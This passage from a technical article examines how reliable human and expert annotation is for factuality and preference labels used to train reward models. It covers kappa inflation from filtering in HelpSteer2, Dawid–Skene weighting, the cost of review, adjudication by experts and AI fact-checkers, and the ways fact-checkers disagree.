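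Wang and colleagues then kept only the three ratings closest to each other. They also clarified the guidelines for unusual cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the request itself is unclear. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation, and removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped every pair in which the remaining helpfulness ratings for either answer differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, they and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations.

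Agreement, measured with quadratic weighted kappa, rose at both stages:

| Attribute | Initial ratings | After the improvements | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Some of this rise in agreement would have occurred even if the labels had not improved. If five people tossed coins to decide whether each claim is true, at least three of them would always match. A project that kept the three closest labels would then have perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, even though the labels were worthless.

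The same thing happens on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Any five ratings from 0 to 4 include three within two points of each other, because at least three must lie between 0 and 2 or between 2 and 4. If the project kept the closest three, the final filter can't have rejected an answer with five usable ratings, so the samples it removed presumably had fewer. The filter also inflates kappa even without extra annotators. If three people rate answers from 0 to 4 at random, their weighted kappa is about 0, but discarding the answers on which they differ by more than two points raises it to 0.50.

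The pattern in the last column of the table is what selection would produce. Annotators did not re-rate anything at this stage, and the filter used only helpfulness ratings. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which nearly duplicates helpfulness in this dataset, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. The earlier rise is harder to interpret because it combines selection with changes to the annotation process. Verbosity is nearly uncorrelated with helpfulness, yet its kappa rose by 0.19 at that stage, so clearer guidelines and the removal of careless annotators probably helped.

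*HelpSteer2-Preference*, the companion dataset of comparisons between answers, reports kappa for the same judgements before and after filtering, which isolates the effect of selection. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest judgements for each comparison, and dropping the 10% of comparisons where these still differed by more than two points, raised kappa to 0.843. Then dropping the 22% of comparisons whose average rounded to zero, meaning neither answer was clearly preferred, raised it to 0.878.

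One of their examples has four judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the comparison is excluded. A fifth judgement favouring either answer would have put three judgements on the same side of zero, where they can differ by at most two points. The comparison would then have been kept, and the fifth annotator would have determined which answer won. Whether such a comparison is excluded or becomes a confident training label therefore depends on how many people judged it.

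NVIDIA's researchers defend the filtering as a way to choose training data. Wang and colleagues note that annotators can disagree because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding, and describe the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise. *HelpSteer2-Preference* argues against training on comparisons where annotators can't confidently establish which answer is better. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 reached 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, while the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer reached 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also used different prompts and took its answers from stronger models, so the improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone.

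This is a reasonable argument about training. In the example with 10,000 claims, a developer who keeps only unanimous labels has 8,584 left, with only about 27 errors. But this discards 63% of the false claims and only 9% of the true ones. In real data, the remaining false claims would mostly be the obvious ones. A developer who needs the discarded claims could instead keep them and use the estimated probability that each claim is false as a soft label.

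The defence doesn't justify using the filtered kappa to measure reliability, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* does when it treats 0.878 as a sign of reliable data. The 0.489 better describes how consistently people made these judgements. A developer can measure the reliability of the final labels by running the whole procedure, including the filtering, with two separate groups of annotators and applying Wong and Paritosh's test for combined labels. If the annotators chose labels by tossing coins, the kappa between the two groups would be about 0, however strictly each group's labels were filtered.

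Wang and colleagues changed who did the labelling for HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025 but kept the filter. They used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Science and engineering tasks required a relevant degree, programming tasks required work experience as a software engineer, and multilingual tasks required fluency. The researchers again kept the three closest of three to five judgements and excluded comparisons where these differed by more than two points. They also removed any comparison that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid answer.

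Kappa was 0.890 overall, ranging from 0.857 for multilingual tasks to 0.897 for programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to recruitment, quality control and filtering. All of these figures come from filtered data, so they can't show how much the specialists contributed. General tasks, which didn't require specialists, scored 0.896, almost the same as programming.

### Weighting annotators by accuracy

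A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates from the labels alone. They had in mind cases such as several clinicians assessing the same patient.

Let $q$ be the share of claims that are false, $s_j$ the share of false claims that annotator $j$ flags, and $t_j$ the share of true claims that the annotator correctly leaves unflagged. If errors are independent, the probability $p$ that a claim is false follows from Bayes' rule:

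$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \prod_{j\ \text{flagged}} \frac{s_j}{1-t_j} \prod_{j\ \text{did not flag}} \frac{1-s_j}{t_j}$$

The method first treats the majority labels as correct to estimate $q$ and every annotator's $s_j$ and $t_j$. It puts these estimates into the formula to calculate $p$ for each claim. It then estimates the error rates again, this time counting a claim with $p = 0.8$ as 80% false and 20% true. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. This is an early use of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm.

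In the earlier example, each flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 0.70/0.03, or about 23, and each missing flag multiplies them by 0.30/0.97, or about 0.31. With prior odds of 1 to 9, one flag out of three gives a 0.20 probability that the claim is false, as in the table. When all annotators are equally accurate, this probability depends only on the number of flags, so weighting the annotators provides no more information than counting flags.

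Annotators' error rates matter for resolving disagreements when some annotators are more accurate than others. Suppose 10% of claims are false and three annotators make errors independently. Ana catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones, while Ben and Carl each catch 50% and wrongly flag 10%. A claim that only Ana flags has a 0.76 probability of being false, and one that only Ben and Carl flag has a 0.22 probability. A majority vote would label the first claim true and the second false, and each label would probably be wrong.

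The method needs at least three annotators. With two, the labels provide only three independent counts, too few to estimate five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each person). It also needs many labels from each person, especially when false claims are rare. If one claim in ten is false, an annotator who labels 100 claims sees about ten false ones. If the annotator catches seven of them, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, even if the developer knew which claims were false. In a project like HelpSteer2, which had 1,000 annotators and where any two rarely rated the same answers, many of the estimates for individual annotators would be poor.

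Shared errors can make weighted labels worse than a vote. If Ben and Carl both rely on the same outdated web page and Ana checks the current law, Ben and Carl will be rated as more accurate because they agree, and Ana's label will get less weight. Developers can guard against this by hiding claims with known answers among the others and using them to estimate each person's error rates directly.

### When a review is worth its cost

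Discussion and expert review cost much more per claim, so the developer has to choose which claims get them. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of labelling a false claim true, $C_{\text{flag}}$ the cost of labelling a true claim false, and $R$ the cost of a review. If a claim is false with probability $p$, labelling it true has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and labelling it false has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{flag}}$. Without a review, the developer would choose the cheaper label. A reviewer who is always right would save that cost, so a review is worthwhile when

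$$\min\{\,p\,C_{\text{miss}},\ (1-p)\,C_{\text{flag}}\,\} > R$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, the rule gives a simple threshold for each row of the earlier table:

| Annotators who flagged the claim | Claims | Wrong labels after a majority vote | Review if a wrong label costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,241 | 27 | 305 times the review |
| One | 951 | 189 | 5 times the review |
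| Two | 465 | 24 | 20 times the review |
| Three | 343 | Fewer than 1 | 1,400 times the review |

At $7.50 per review, a claim with one flag is worth reviewing if a wrong label costs more than about $38, and a claim with two flags if it costs more than about $148. Both are split votes, but reviewing claims with one flag corrects about four times as many wrong labels per review, so a project that sends all split votes to an expert in random order would waste some of its budget.

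One kind of error may also be more harmful than the other. If missing a false claim is more than about four times as bad as wrongly flagging a true one, a claim that only one annotator flagged should be labelled false unless someone reviews it.

Few developers can estimate the monetary cost of a wrong label in a reward model's training data. With a fixed budget they don't need to, because they can rank claims by the expected harm from a wrong label and review them from the top until the budget is spent. To rank them, they only need to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. In the example, if the reviewer made no mistakes, 951 reviews of the claims with one flag would correct 189 labels, while 951 reviews of randomly chosen claims would correct about 23.

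Reviewers make mistakes, so following their verdicts can increase the number of wrong labels. Suppose an expert catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. Following the expert's verdict on the claims with one flag would reduce the number of wrong labels from 189 to 34. On the claims with two flags, it would increase the number from 24 to 45, because nearly all of these claims are false and the expert would miss a tenth of the false ones. The developer should therefore treat the expert as one more annotator in Dawid and Skene's formula, with a large weight. A claim with two flags that this expert calls true still has a 0.66 probability of being false.

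### Discussion

Discussion helps most when one annotator has noticed something that the other missed. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, two of the researchers independently judged whether 222 texts were consistent with their sources. They agreed on 75.7% of the texts (kappa 0.486) before discussing their disagreements, and on 93.2% (kappa 0.851) afterward.

The second kappa shows that most disputes could be settled, but it doesn't measure reliability, because the labels are no longer independent. The direction of the label changes is more informative. In 69.3% of them, a researcher switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because the other had spotted a contradiction. If one researcher had been giving in to the other, there would be no obvious reason for the changes to favour one label.

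Deference is a serious problem when annotators differ in expertise. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a benchmark from research reports written by AI systems that search the web. In a pilot, they found that second annotators from a slightly different field, even just another speciality within language-model research, often deferred to the first annotator or reached the same superficial judgement. This can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Huang and colleagues give no figures for how often it happened.

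A project can limit deference among annotators by having each one record a label and a source before seeing anyone else's. It can then calculate agreement from these first labels and use discussion only to set the final label. Recording who changed their mind, and what evidence persuaded them, would also help distinguish annotators who corrected a mistake from those who gave in.

### Expert adjudication

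Experts can judge disputes well even if they label poorly on their own. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check reports in their own specialities. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and 120 of these contained deliberate errors. Working alone, the students labelled 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%), even though their full payment depended on passing a hidden test. In at least 33 of the 56 claims they got wrong, they missed a deliberate error.

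The same experts then reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of three AI fact-checkers, one per round, and changed their own labels when they found an AI's evidence stronger. After the third round, 130 of the 143 labels were correct (90.9%). The results of the first round show how this worked:

| Before the review | Claims | Expert's label correct after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and AI both right | 64 | 64 |
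| Only the AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted most good corrections and rejected most bad ones, so they weren't just copying the AI. But no labels improved where the experts and the AI had both been wrong. An adjudicator who reviews only disputes can choose the better of two answers but is unlikely to find an error that both sides share. Progress in the later rounds depended on better fact-checkers that raised new objections.

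Someone who rejected all 143 claims would have scored 84%, so the experts' final score of 90.9% is better evidence that they learned to spot errors than that they could recognise true claims.

The project took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. The experts labelled all 621 claims in the test set, then reviewed 361, 247 and 182 of them in three successive rounds. The initial labelling took 65.5% of the time they spent on the test set. Huang and colleagues calculated that reviewing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 85.3% for half and 76.2% for a quarter.

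Adjudication can also uncover errors that ordinary annotators miss, as Cecil and Freedman (2026) found in *Beyond Majority Vote*. They studied short sections of chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. Among 1,741 sections that contained claims, these annotators disagreed about whether 402 contained an error, and unanimously found an error in only six.

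GPT-5 then flagged possible errors in 389 further sections. These and a few others brought the total to adjudicate to 834. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers adjudicated the sections separately, and the fact-checkers had to find published evidence. An individual first annotator had caught only 21% of the errors the medical experts confirmed and 20% of those the fact-checkers confirmed.

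Majority voting is harmful when each annotator misses most errors. If three annotators each catch 20% of the errors independently, a majority vote misses 90%, compared with 80% for one annotator, because two of them seldom notice the same error. Counting any single flag as an error would catch 49%. Keeping only unanimous labels, as some projects do to ensure quality, would be worse still. On the sections where the first annotators all agreed, only 2% of the errors GPT-5 flagged appeared to be real when judged against those annotators' labels, compared with 90% against the adjudicated labels.

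The study probably makes the first annotators look worse than they were. The adjudicators could read comments from earlier annotators and GPT-5 before making their final decision, and a persuasive comment could have led them to confirm an error that wasn't there. They also counted some missing information and faulty citations as errors, although the first annotators' instructions had excluded checking references. However, the medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgements, which they made before reading the comments.

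The adjudicators were not very consistent either. Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections and agreed on 92 (81%), but in 90 of those both found an error. When one expert found no error, the other agreed only 15% of the time, barely above the 11% expected by chance. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections. This much disagreement makes one adjudicator's verdict a weak basis for a final label. A cautious developer would get a second opinion on important claims and record those on which the experts still disagree.

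Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing dataset about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. They gave medical experts a sample of sections on which GPT-5 disagreed with the dataset's labels. The experts judged that 78% of the sampled sections that only GPT-5 had flagged did contain an error. Some of these errors were trivial or outside the original project's definition of an error, but one was a potentially harmful statement about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

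### Using models to choose labels for review

Reviewers can't use disagreement between annotators to find errors when each claim has only one label, or when all the annotators made the same error. In these cases, a language model can provide a second opinion. Nahum and colleagues tested this on four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark collection whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with a source passage, not whether it is correct.

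They took 160 examples from each dataset and had four language models judge them, using four different prompts per model. Averaging the resulting probabilities gave one verdict for each example. Whenever this verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either answer:

| Dataset | Type of text | Labels the models disputed | Labels found to be wrong |
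|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims for fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The models disagreed with 182 of the 640 labels, and 84 of those labels were wrong. A reviewer who checked 182 labels at random would have found about 24 of these errors. The error rate was higher, at over two thirds, among labels where the models were more than 95% confident in a different answer. A developer can use this confidence as $p$ in the cost rule after checking on a sample how often the models are right at each confidence level.

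The reviewers in this study did not know which answer came from the models, unlike Huang and colleagues' experts, who read the AI's arguments. Hiding the arguments protects reviewers from being persuaded of something false, but they may then overlook the same detail as the original annotator. A project can limit both risks if reviewers record a verdict first, then read the model's reasons and note whether they change their minds.

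Correcting the labels changed which models looked best. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on the uncorrected labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. Some of this shift probably reflects real errors in the benchmark, but the procedure also favours the four models, including GPT-4, whose combined verdict determined which labels were reviewed. Nobody rechecked the examples on which that verdict matched the original label, so corrections could raise the verdict's measured accuracy but not lower it.

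The same bias would affect a training set, because the labels would gradually move towards the predictions of whichever models selected them for review. To measure the remaining errors, the developer also needs to review a random sample of the labels that the models did not flag. If reviewers checked 200 of these and found six wrong, the error rate among the unflagged labels would be about 3%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 6%.

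## The assumption that every claim has one correct label

Kappa and alpha depend only on how the annotators' labels match each other. A developer who turns one of them into an error rate adds three assumptions. The formula used earlier for balanced claims shows where each one comes in:

$$P_o = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Defining $p$ as the probability that an annotator gives the right label assumes that every claim has exactly one right label. Multiplying $p$ by $p$ assumes that errors are independent, so that one annotator's mistake on a claim doesn't make the other more likely to get it wrong. Using the same $p$ twice assumes that both annotators are equally accurate. Real projects violate all three assumptions, and some violations raise the calculated error rate while others lower it.

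### Errors that annotators share

Annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake, because they read the same wrong page or learned the same misconception at school. If two annotators are each right on 94.7% of a balanced set of claims and make mistakes independently, they agree on 90% of the claims, and the error rate calculated from their agreement is correct at 5.3%. But if widely copied web pages mislead both annotators on 5% of the claims, half of them true and half false, and they are as accurate as before on the rest, agreement rises to 90.5% because they always match where they are both misled. The calculated error rate falls to 5.0%, while the real one rises to 10.0%.

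A majority vote of three would still leave 5.8% of the labels wrong, and no number of votes would bring the figure below 5%.

Shared errors are more harmful when few claims are false. Suppose 100 claims out of 1,000 are false, and popular myths lead every annotator to accept 50 of them. If the annotators make no other mistakes, they agree on everything and kappa is 1, but they have missed half of the false claims.

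Telling annotators to search the web doesn't always prevent this. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that searching can make people more likely to believe false news. The participants judged articles soon after publication, when there may be little reliable coverage, so the effect could be smaller for older claims. But two annotators who search for the same claim on the same search engine will see similar results, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers treated the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers as the truth, so their labels can't reveal a mistake that most of the six shared.

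Using language models as annotators may make the problem worse. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that models rating chatbot answers tended to agree with each other more than people did, and suggested that this may reflect bias and a lack of diversity among the models.

A developer can look for shared errors by having someone recheck a random sample of the claims the annotators agreed on, without using any source the annotators cited. For a claim about consumer law, that could mean reading the statute instead of news articles. In the example, a sample of 200 agreed labels should contain fewer than one error (about 0.3%) if errors are independent, but about 12 with the misleading web pages.

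### Annotators who are not interchangeable

Suppose a doctor and a lawyer label a balanced set of claims, half about medicine and half about law. Each is right on 99% of claims in their own field and 80% in the other's. They agree on 79.4% of the claims, which gives a kappa of 0.59 and a calculated error rate of 11.7%, fairly close to the real average of 10.5%. But the overall kappa doesn't show that the developer could cut the error rate to 1% by sending the medical claims to the doctor and the legal claims to the lawyer.

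Groups of annotators can also look more alike than they are. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compares two kinds of volunteer fact-checking on Twitter. Community Notes contributors write and rate notes on tweets, while "snopers" reply to a tweet with a link to a professional fact-check. When both groups had checked the same tweet, their majority verdicts matched 80.2% of the time. Individual Notes contributors matched their own group's majority verdict 83.1% of the time on average. Each contributor's own vote counts towards that majority, which can raise the figure.

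The two groups agreed on 80% of tweets overall, but they agreed much more often on those judged misleading than on those judged not misleading. A developer who replaced the professional verdicts with the crowd's would therefore change more than 20% of the "not misleading" labels.

### Claims with more than one defensible label

Some claims have no single right label until someone makes them more precise. "The city has eight million residents" may be true of the metropolitan area and false of the city itself. Whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon depends partly on where geographers place each river's source.

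Suppose 10% of claims are vague and annotators are equally likely to choose either label for them. On the other 90%, each annotator is right 98% of the time. Overall agreement is 91.5%, and the error rate calculated from it is 4.5%, more than twice the annotators' 2% error rate on clear claims. Vague claims therefore raise the calculated error rate. Errors that annotators share lower it, so a dataset with both problems can have a plausible error rate because the two effects partly cancel out.

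Collecting more votes doesn't necessarily reveal which claims are vague. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) distinguishes between the one label an annotator picks and the set of labels the annotator would accept. If 70 of 100 annotators pick "supported" and 30 pick "not supported", it could be that each annotator accepts only the label they picked. It could also be that 40 accept only "supported" and the other 60 would accept either label, with half of them picking each. The votes are the same in both cases, but in the second case nobody thinks "supported" is wrong.

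Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when annotators make no mistakes, their picks don't determine which labels they would accept unless the task has a separate option for every set of labels an annotator might accept. For a true-or-false task, that means adding an option for "either label is reasonable". In their simulations, one rating per item with the full set of options was as useful for choosing an automated judge as three ratings per item without it.

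They also tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The original raters had not said which other labels they would have accepted, so the researchers had to assume a probability that someone who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". At 0.3, the usual method, which picks the judge that best matches the majority labels, chose one that made the same filtering decision as the human raters on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best judge available. At 0.2 or lower, the usual method picked the best judge, so the size of the problem depends on a probability that nobody measured.

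Toxicity is also more open to interpretation than most factual claims. Annotators often overlook a second reading, as they did in *Verifying the Verifiers*, so the extra option should supplement independent labels rather than replace them.

Researchers can also find defensible alternatives by showing people a finished label and asking whether it is acceptable. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021) did this for entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right Wikipedia page. Workers checked links from eight human-labelled datasets and from two models. They accepted the models' links about as often as the human ones, and sometimes more often, although conventional scoring had counted many of the models' links as errors.

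Ding and colleagues note that people tend to accept whatever they are shown, so the near-perfect acceptance rates are weak evidence of how good the links were. Comparing the models with the gold labels is more informative, because this tendency should affect acceptance of both.

### Why annotators prefer different answers

Reward models trained on preferences depend on a similar assumption, that annotators who choose different answers are making noisy measurements of the same quality. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this on the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators favoured opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. They then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the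 causes, often more than one for each:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer, including false statements | 14% | 24% |

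Most of the remaining causes involved answers that refused a request. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for matching the full set).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect what individuals want from an answer, and the table supports this. But the last row matters most for factuality, because in up to a quarter of the disagreements, an answer contained an error that some annotators may have missed or considered unimportant. If a developer treats these cases as differences in taste, a preference for an answer whose error went unnoticed counts as legitimate. Separate factuality labels would help distinguish annotators who noticed the error and liked the answer anyway from those who missed it.

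The scores from standard reward models barely reflect disagreement between annotators. One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly favoured opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts a distribution of ratings for each answer. It distinguished divided comparisons from agreed ones more accurately, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

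In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators always have a preference to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types: answers that reflect no preference, preferences made up on the spot, answers produced by a badly designed question, and genuine preferences. They propose telling these apart by checking whether annotators answer consistently when a question is repeated later, reworded or presented in a different order. Using two existing datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes,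 so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the usual assumptions are reasonable when annotators understand the question in the same way and have stable views, which is more likely for factual claims than for harm. For factual claims, the nearest equivalent to an absent preference is a guess by an annotator who found no evidence but had to choose "true" or "false". Having annotators label some claims again a few weeks later would expose many of these guesses, but not false beliefs, because someone who is sure of a myth will give the same wrong answer each time.

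One round of disagreement does not reliably identify the claims that are ambiguous in themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students rate chatbot answers one at a time and also compare the same answers in pairs. The items they disagreed on most in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only two people judged each item, so chance would have kept the overlap low even if the same items were always hard. Still, the result is a reason to rephrase the question before concluding that a claim is contested.

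### How often professional fact-checkers agree

If factual claims usually have one correct label, trained people with enough time should mostly find it. Evidence from professional fact-checkers at first suggests that they don't. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, three fact-checkers sorted the same news articles into categories. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, only two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. On average, two fact-checkers therefore agreed on about 63% of the articles. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38.

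Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, looked into the reasons for such differences. They used software to match claims checked by two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, between 2016 and 2022. The ratings were identical for 521 of the 749 matched claims (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228:

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims | Example |
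|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 | Snopes can rate a claim "Satire" or "Miscaptioned" |
| Different focus | 59 | Both found that Congress had not raised its members' pay by 21%, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had grown |
| Different claims | 57 | "Five people died" in the Capitol riot, against "Only one person died on that day" |
| Different timing | 13 | Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX's vaccination "Unproven", and PolitiFact called it "False" three days later |
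| Contradiction | 1 | Whether the politician Ben Carson wanted illegal immigrants who voted to lose their citizenship |

Even the single contradiction was about wording. Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, and PolitiFact thought it could mean any American.

Leaving out the 57 pairs that were not the same claim raises agreement to 75%. The figure of one contradiction in 749 overstates agreement because it counts the 59 differences in focus as agreement, even though a reward model would receive different labels for those claims. The two organisations also don't always work independently. PolitiFact's article about DMX, for example, cited the one from Snopes. Both organisations choose what to check, and only about 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rated a claim true or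 mostly true, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary claims that nobody found suspicious.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) has a similar limitation. It compared how *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated statements that Donald Trump made during his first term as president, and found moderate agreement on how deceptive a statement was and nearly complete agreement on whether it was false or misleading. But the *Post*'s database contained only false or misleading statements, and the main comparison used 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse, so the two could hardly disagree about the overall verdict. The researchers also searched the *Post*'s database for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, but they looked only for verbatim matches, which would have missed the same claim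 in other words.

These studies suggest that professionals disagree mostly about the boundaries between categories and what a statement means, and much less about the facts. They don't show how often professionals agree on a wrong answer.

### Three positions on disagreement

Researchers who treat disagreement as error try to remove it. Majority votes, the Dawid–Skene method and NVIDIA's filtering of HelpSteer2 all produce one label per item. The argument for a single label is strongest when anyone can check the answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives the example of counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. If two annotators report different counts, at least one has miscounted, and training a model on both counts has no benefit.

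Others want to keep disagreement as information. Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) lists the belief in a single truth among seven myths about human annotation, and treats disagreement as a possible sign that the text or the labels are ambiguous. Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should account for this variation when they build datasets and when they train and evaluate models. Their best argument is that a single label discards how strongly annotators agreed. After a majority vote, a claim that all ten annotators call true gets the same label as one that only six call true. A model trained on the full distribution of labels could learn which claims to state plainly and which to qualify.

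The main reply is that factual questions, unlike questions of taste, usually have answers, so a distribution of labels can preserve plain mistakes. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, individual annotators caught only about a fifth of the errors that experts later confirmed in medical answers. A distribution would record each of these errors as roughly 20% false and 80% fine. Those percentages reflect how easy the error is to overlook, not how strong the evidence for the statement is, and a reward model trained on them would learn to approve such statements. Kraus and Kroll support keeping disagreement in subjective tasks, but they too reject keeping every label, because some disagreement is always noise.

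Defenders of distributions can answer that they would screen out careless annotators first. Screening works if the project checks annotators against planted claims with known answers. If it instead removes people who often disagree with the others, it may remove the one person who found the errors.

A distribution also mixes different kinds of uncertainty. A value of 0.7 could mean that a claim with a definite answer has a 70% chance of being true, or that 70% of people read an unclear sentence in a way that makes it true. More evidence would move the value towards 0 or 1 in the first case but wouldn't help in the second, where the sentence needs to be clearer. A reward model that receives only the number can't distinguish the two cases.

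A third position is that a label is true only relative to stated evidence and a stated standard. Benchmark builders often take this approach. Min and colleagues, for example, had freelancers judge claims against Wikipedia alone. This lets other people repeat the check, and it can show that two labels that seem to conflict are compatible. The claim that a city has eight million residents, for instance, may be true for the metropolitan area but false within the city limits.

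A strict standard can lead annotators to agree about the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who wrote very detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their annotators agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of home-video mishaps, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A factuality project could make the same mistake by defining "true" as "stated on at least two websites". Annotators would agree more often, but they would label a falsehood true whenever one site had copied it from another.

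The most defensible policy for factuality labels combines the three. Every label should come with the evidence and standard behind it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether two annotators answered the same question. Disagreement should count as a probable error until someone has looked for its cause. A distribution of labels is appropriate for the disputes that remain, provided the annotators know the subject.

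### Sorting a disagreement by its cause

Each annotator should write one sentence saying what would make the claim false, in addition to independently recording a label and passage. A reviewer then compares the two sentences. If they describe different conditions, the annotators judged different claims and the claim's wording is unclear. The reviewer should also check that both annotators understood the labels the same way, since many of the differences between Snopes and PolitiFact came from their rating categories.

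If the annotators did judge the same claim, the reviewer gives each of them the other's passage and asks for a new label, but withholds the other's label and arguments to limit deference. An annotator who changes the label because of the new passage was missing evidence, while one who changes it after rereading their original passage made a mistake the first time. If both say that the passages don't settle the question, evidence is still missing and someone needs to search further.

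If the two annotators still disagree, two specialists label the claim from the combined evidence without seeing the earlier labels. If the specialists agree, the annotator who chose the other label was probably mistaken. If the specialists also disagree, and each can explain why the evidence favours their label, the disagreement is real rather than an annotator's mistake.

| Cause | Example | Label to use |
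|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An annotator reads the wrong row of a table | The corrected label |
| Missing evidence | Only one annotator finds the official record | The label that the combined evidence supports, or "not decidable" if it settles nothing, with the date of the search |
| Unclear wording | Carson's "anyone" | A separate label for each reading, after rewriting the claim; one label if every reasonable reading gives the same answer |
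| Real dispute | Economists disagree about the effects of a country's debt | "Disputed", with the specialists' positions and evidence |

A reward model that scores claims as true or false can use the corrected labels and the rewritten claims directly. For a disputed claim, a developer could reward answers that describe the dispute accurately and penalise those that present one side as settled. Claims that remain "not decidable" should not count as false, because the model being trained would then learn to avoid true statements that are hard to check. An answer could still lose points for stating such a claim confidently.

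Sorting every disagreement this way would be expensive, but a random sample is enough to correct the error estimate. Suppose two annotators disagree on 10% of claims, and a reviewer sorts a random sample of 100 disagreements into 40 mistakes, 25 cases of missing evidence, 30 of unclear wording and 5 real disputes. If the combined evidence settles all 25 cases of missing evidence, one annotator was wrong in 65 of the 100 disagreements, which corresponds to 6.5% of all claims. Not counting claims that both got wrong, the annotators' average error rate is therefore about 3.3%, instead of the 5% that the raw disagreement implies.

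## Facts that change after they are labelled

The correct label for many claims depends on the date, but the error estimates so far treat it as fixed. "China is the world's most populous country" was true for decades and became false in 2023, when India overtook it according to United Nations estimates. An annotator who marked the claim true in 2020 was right, but a reward model trained on that label today would learn to approve a false statement.

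### Four reasons to change a label

A later check can contradict a label because the world changed, as it did for China. Only this makes a label stale.

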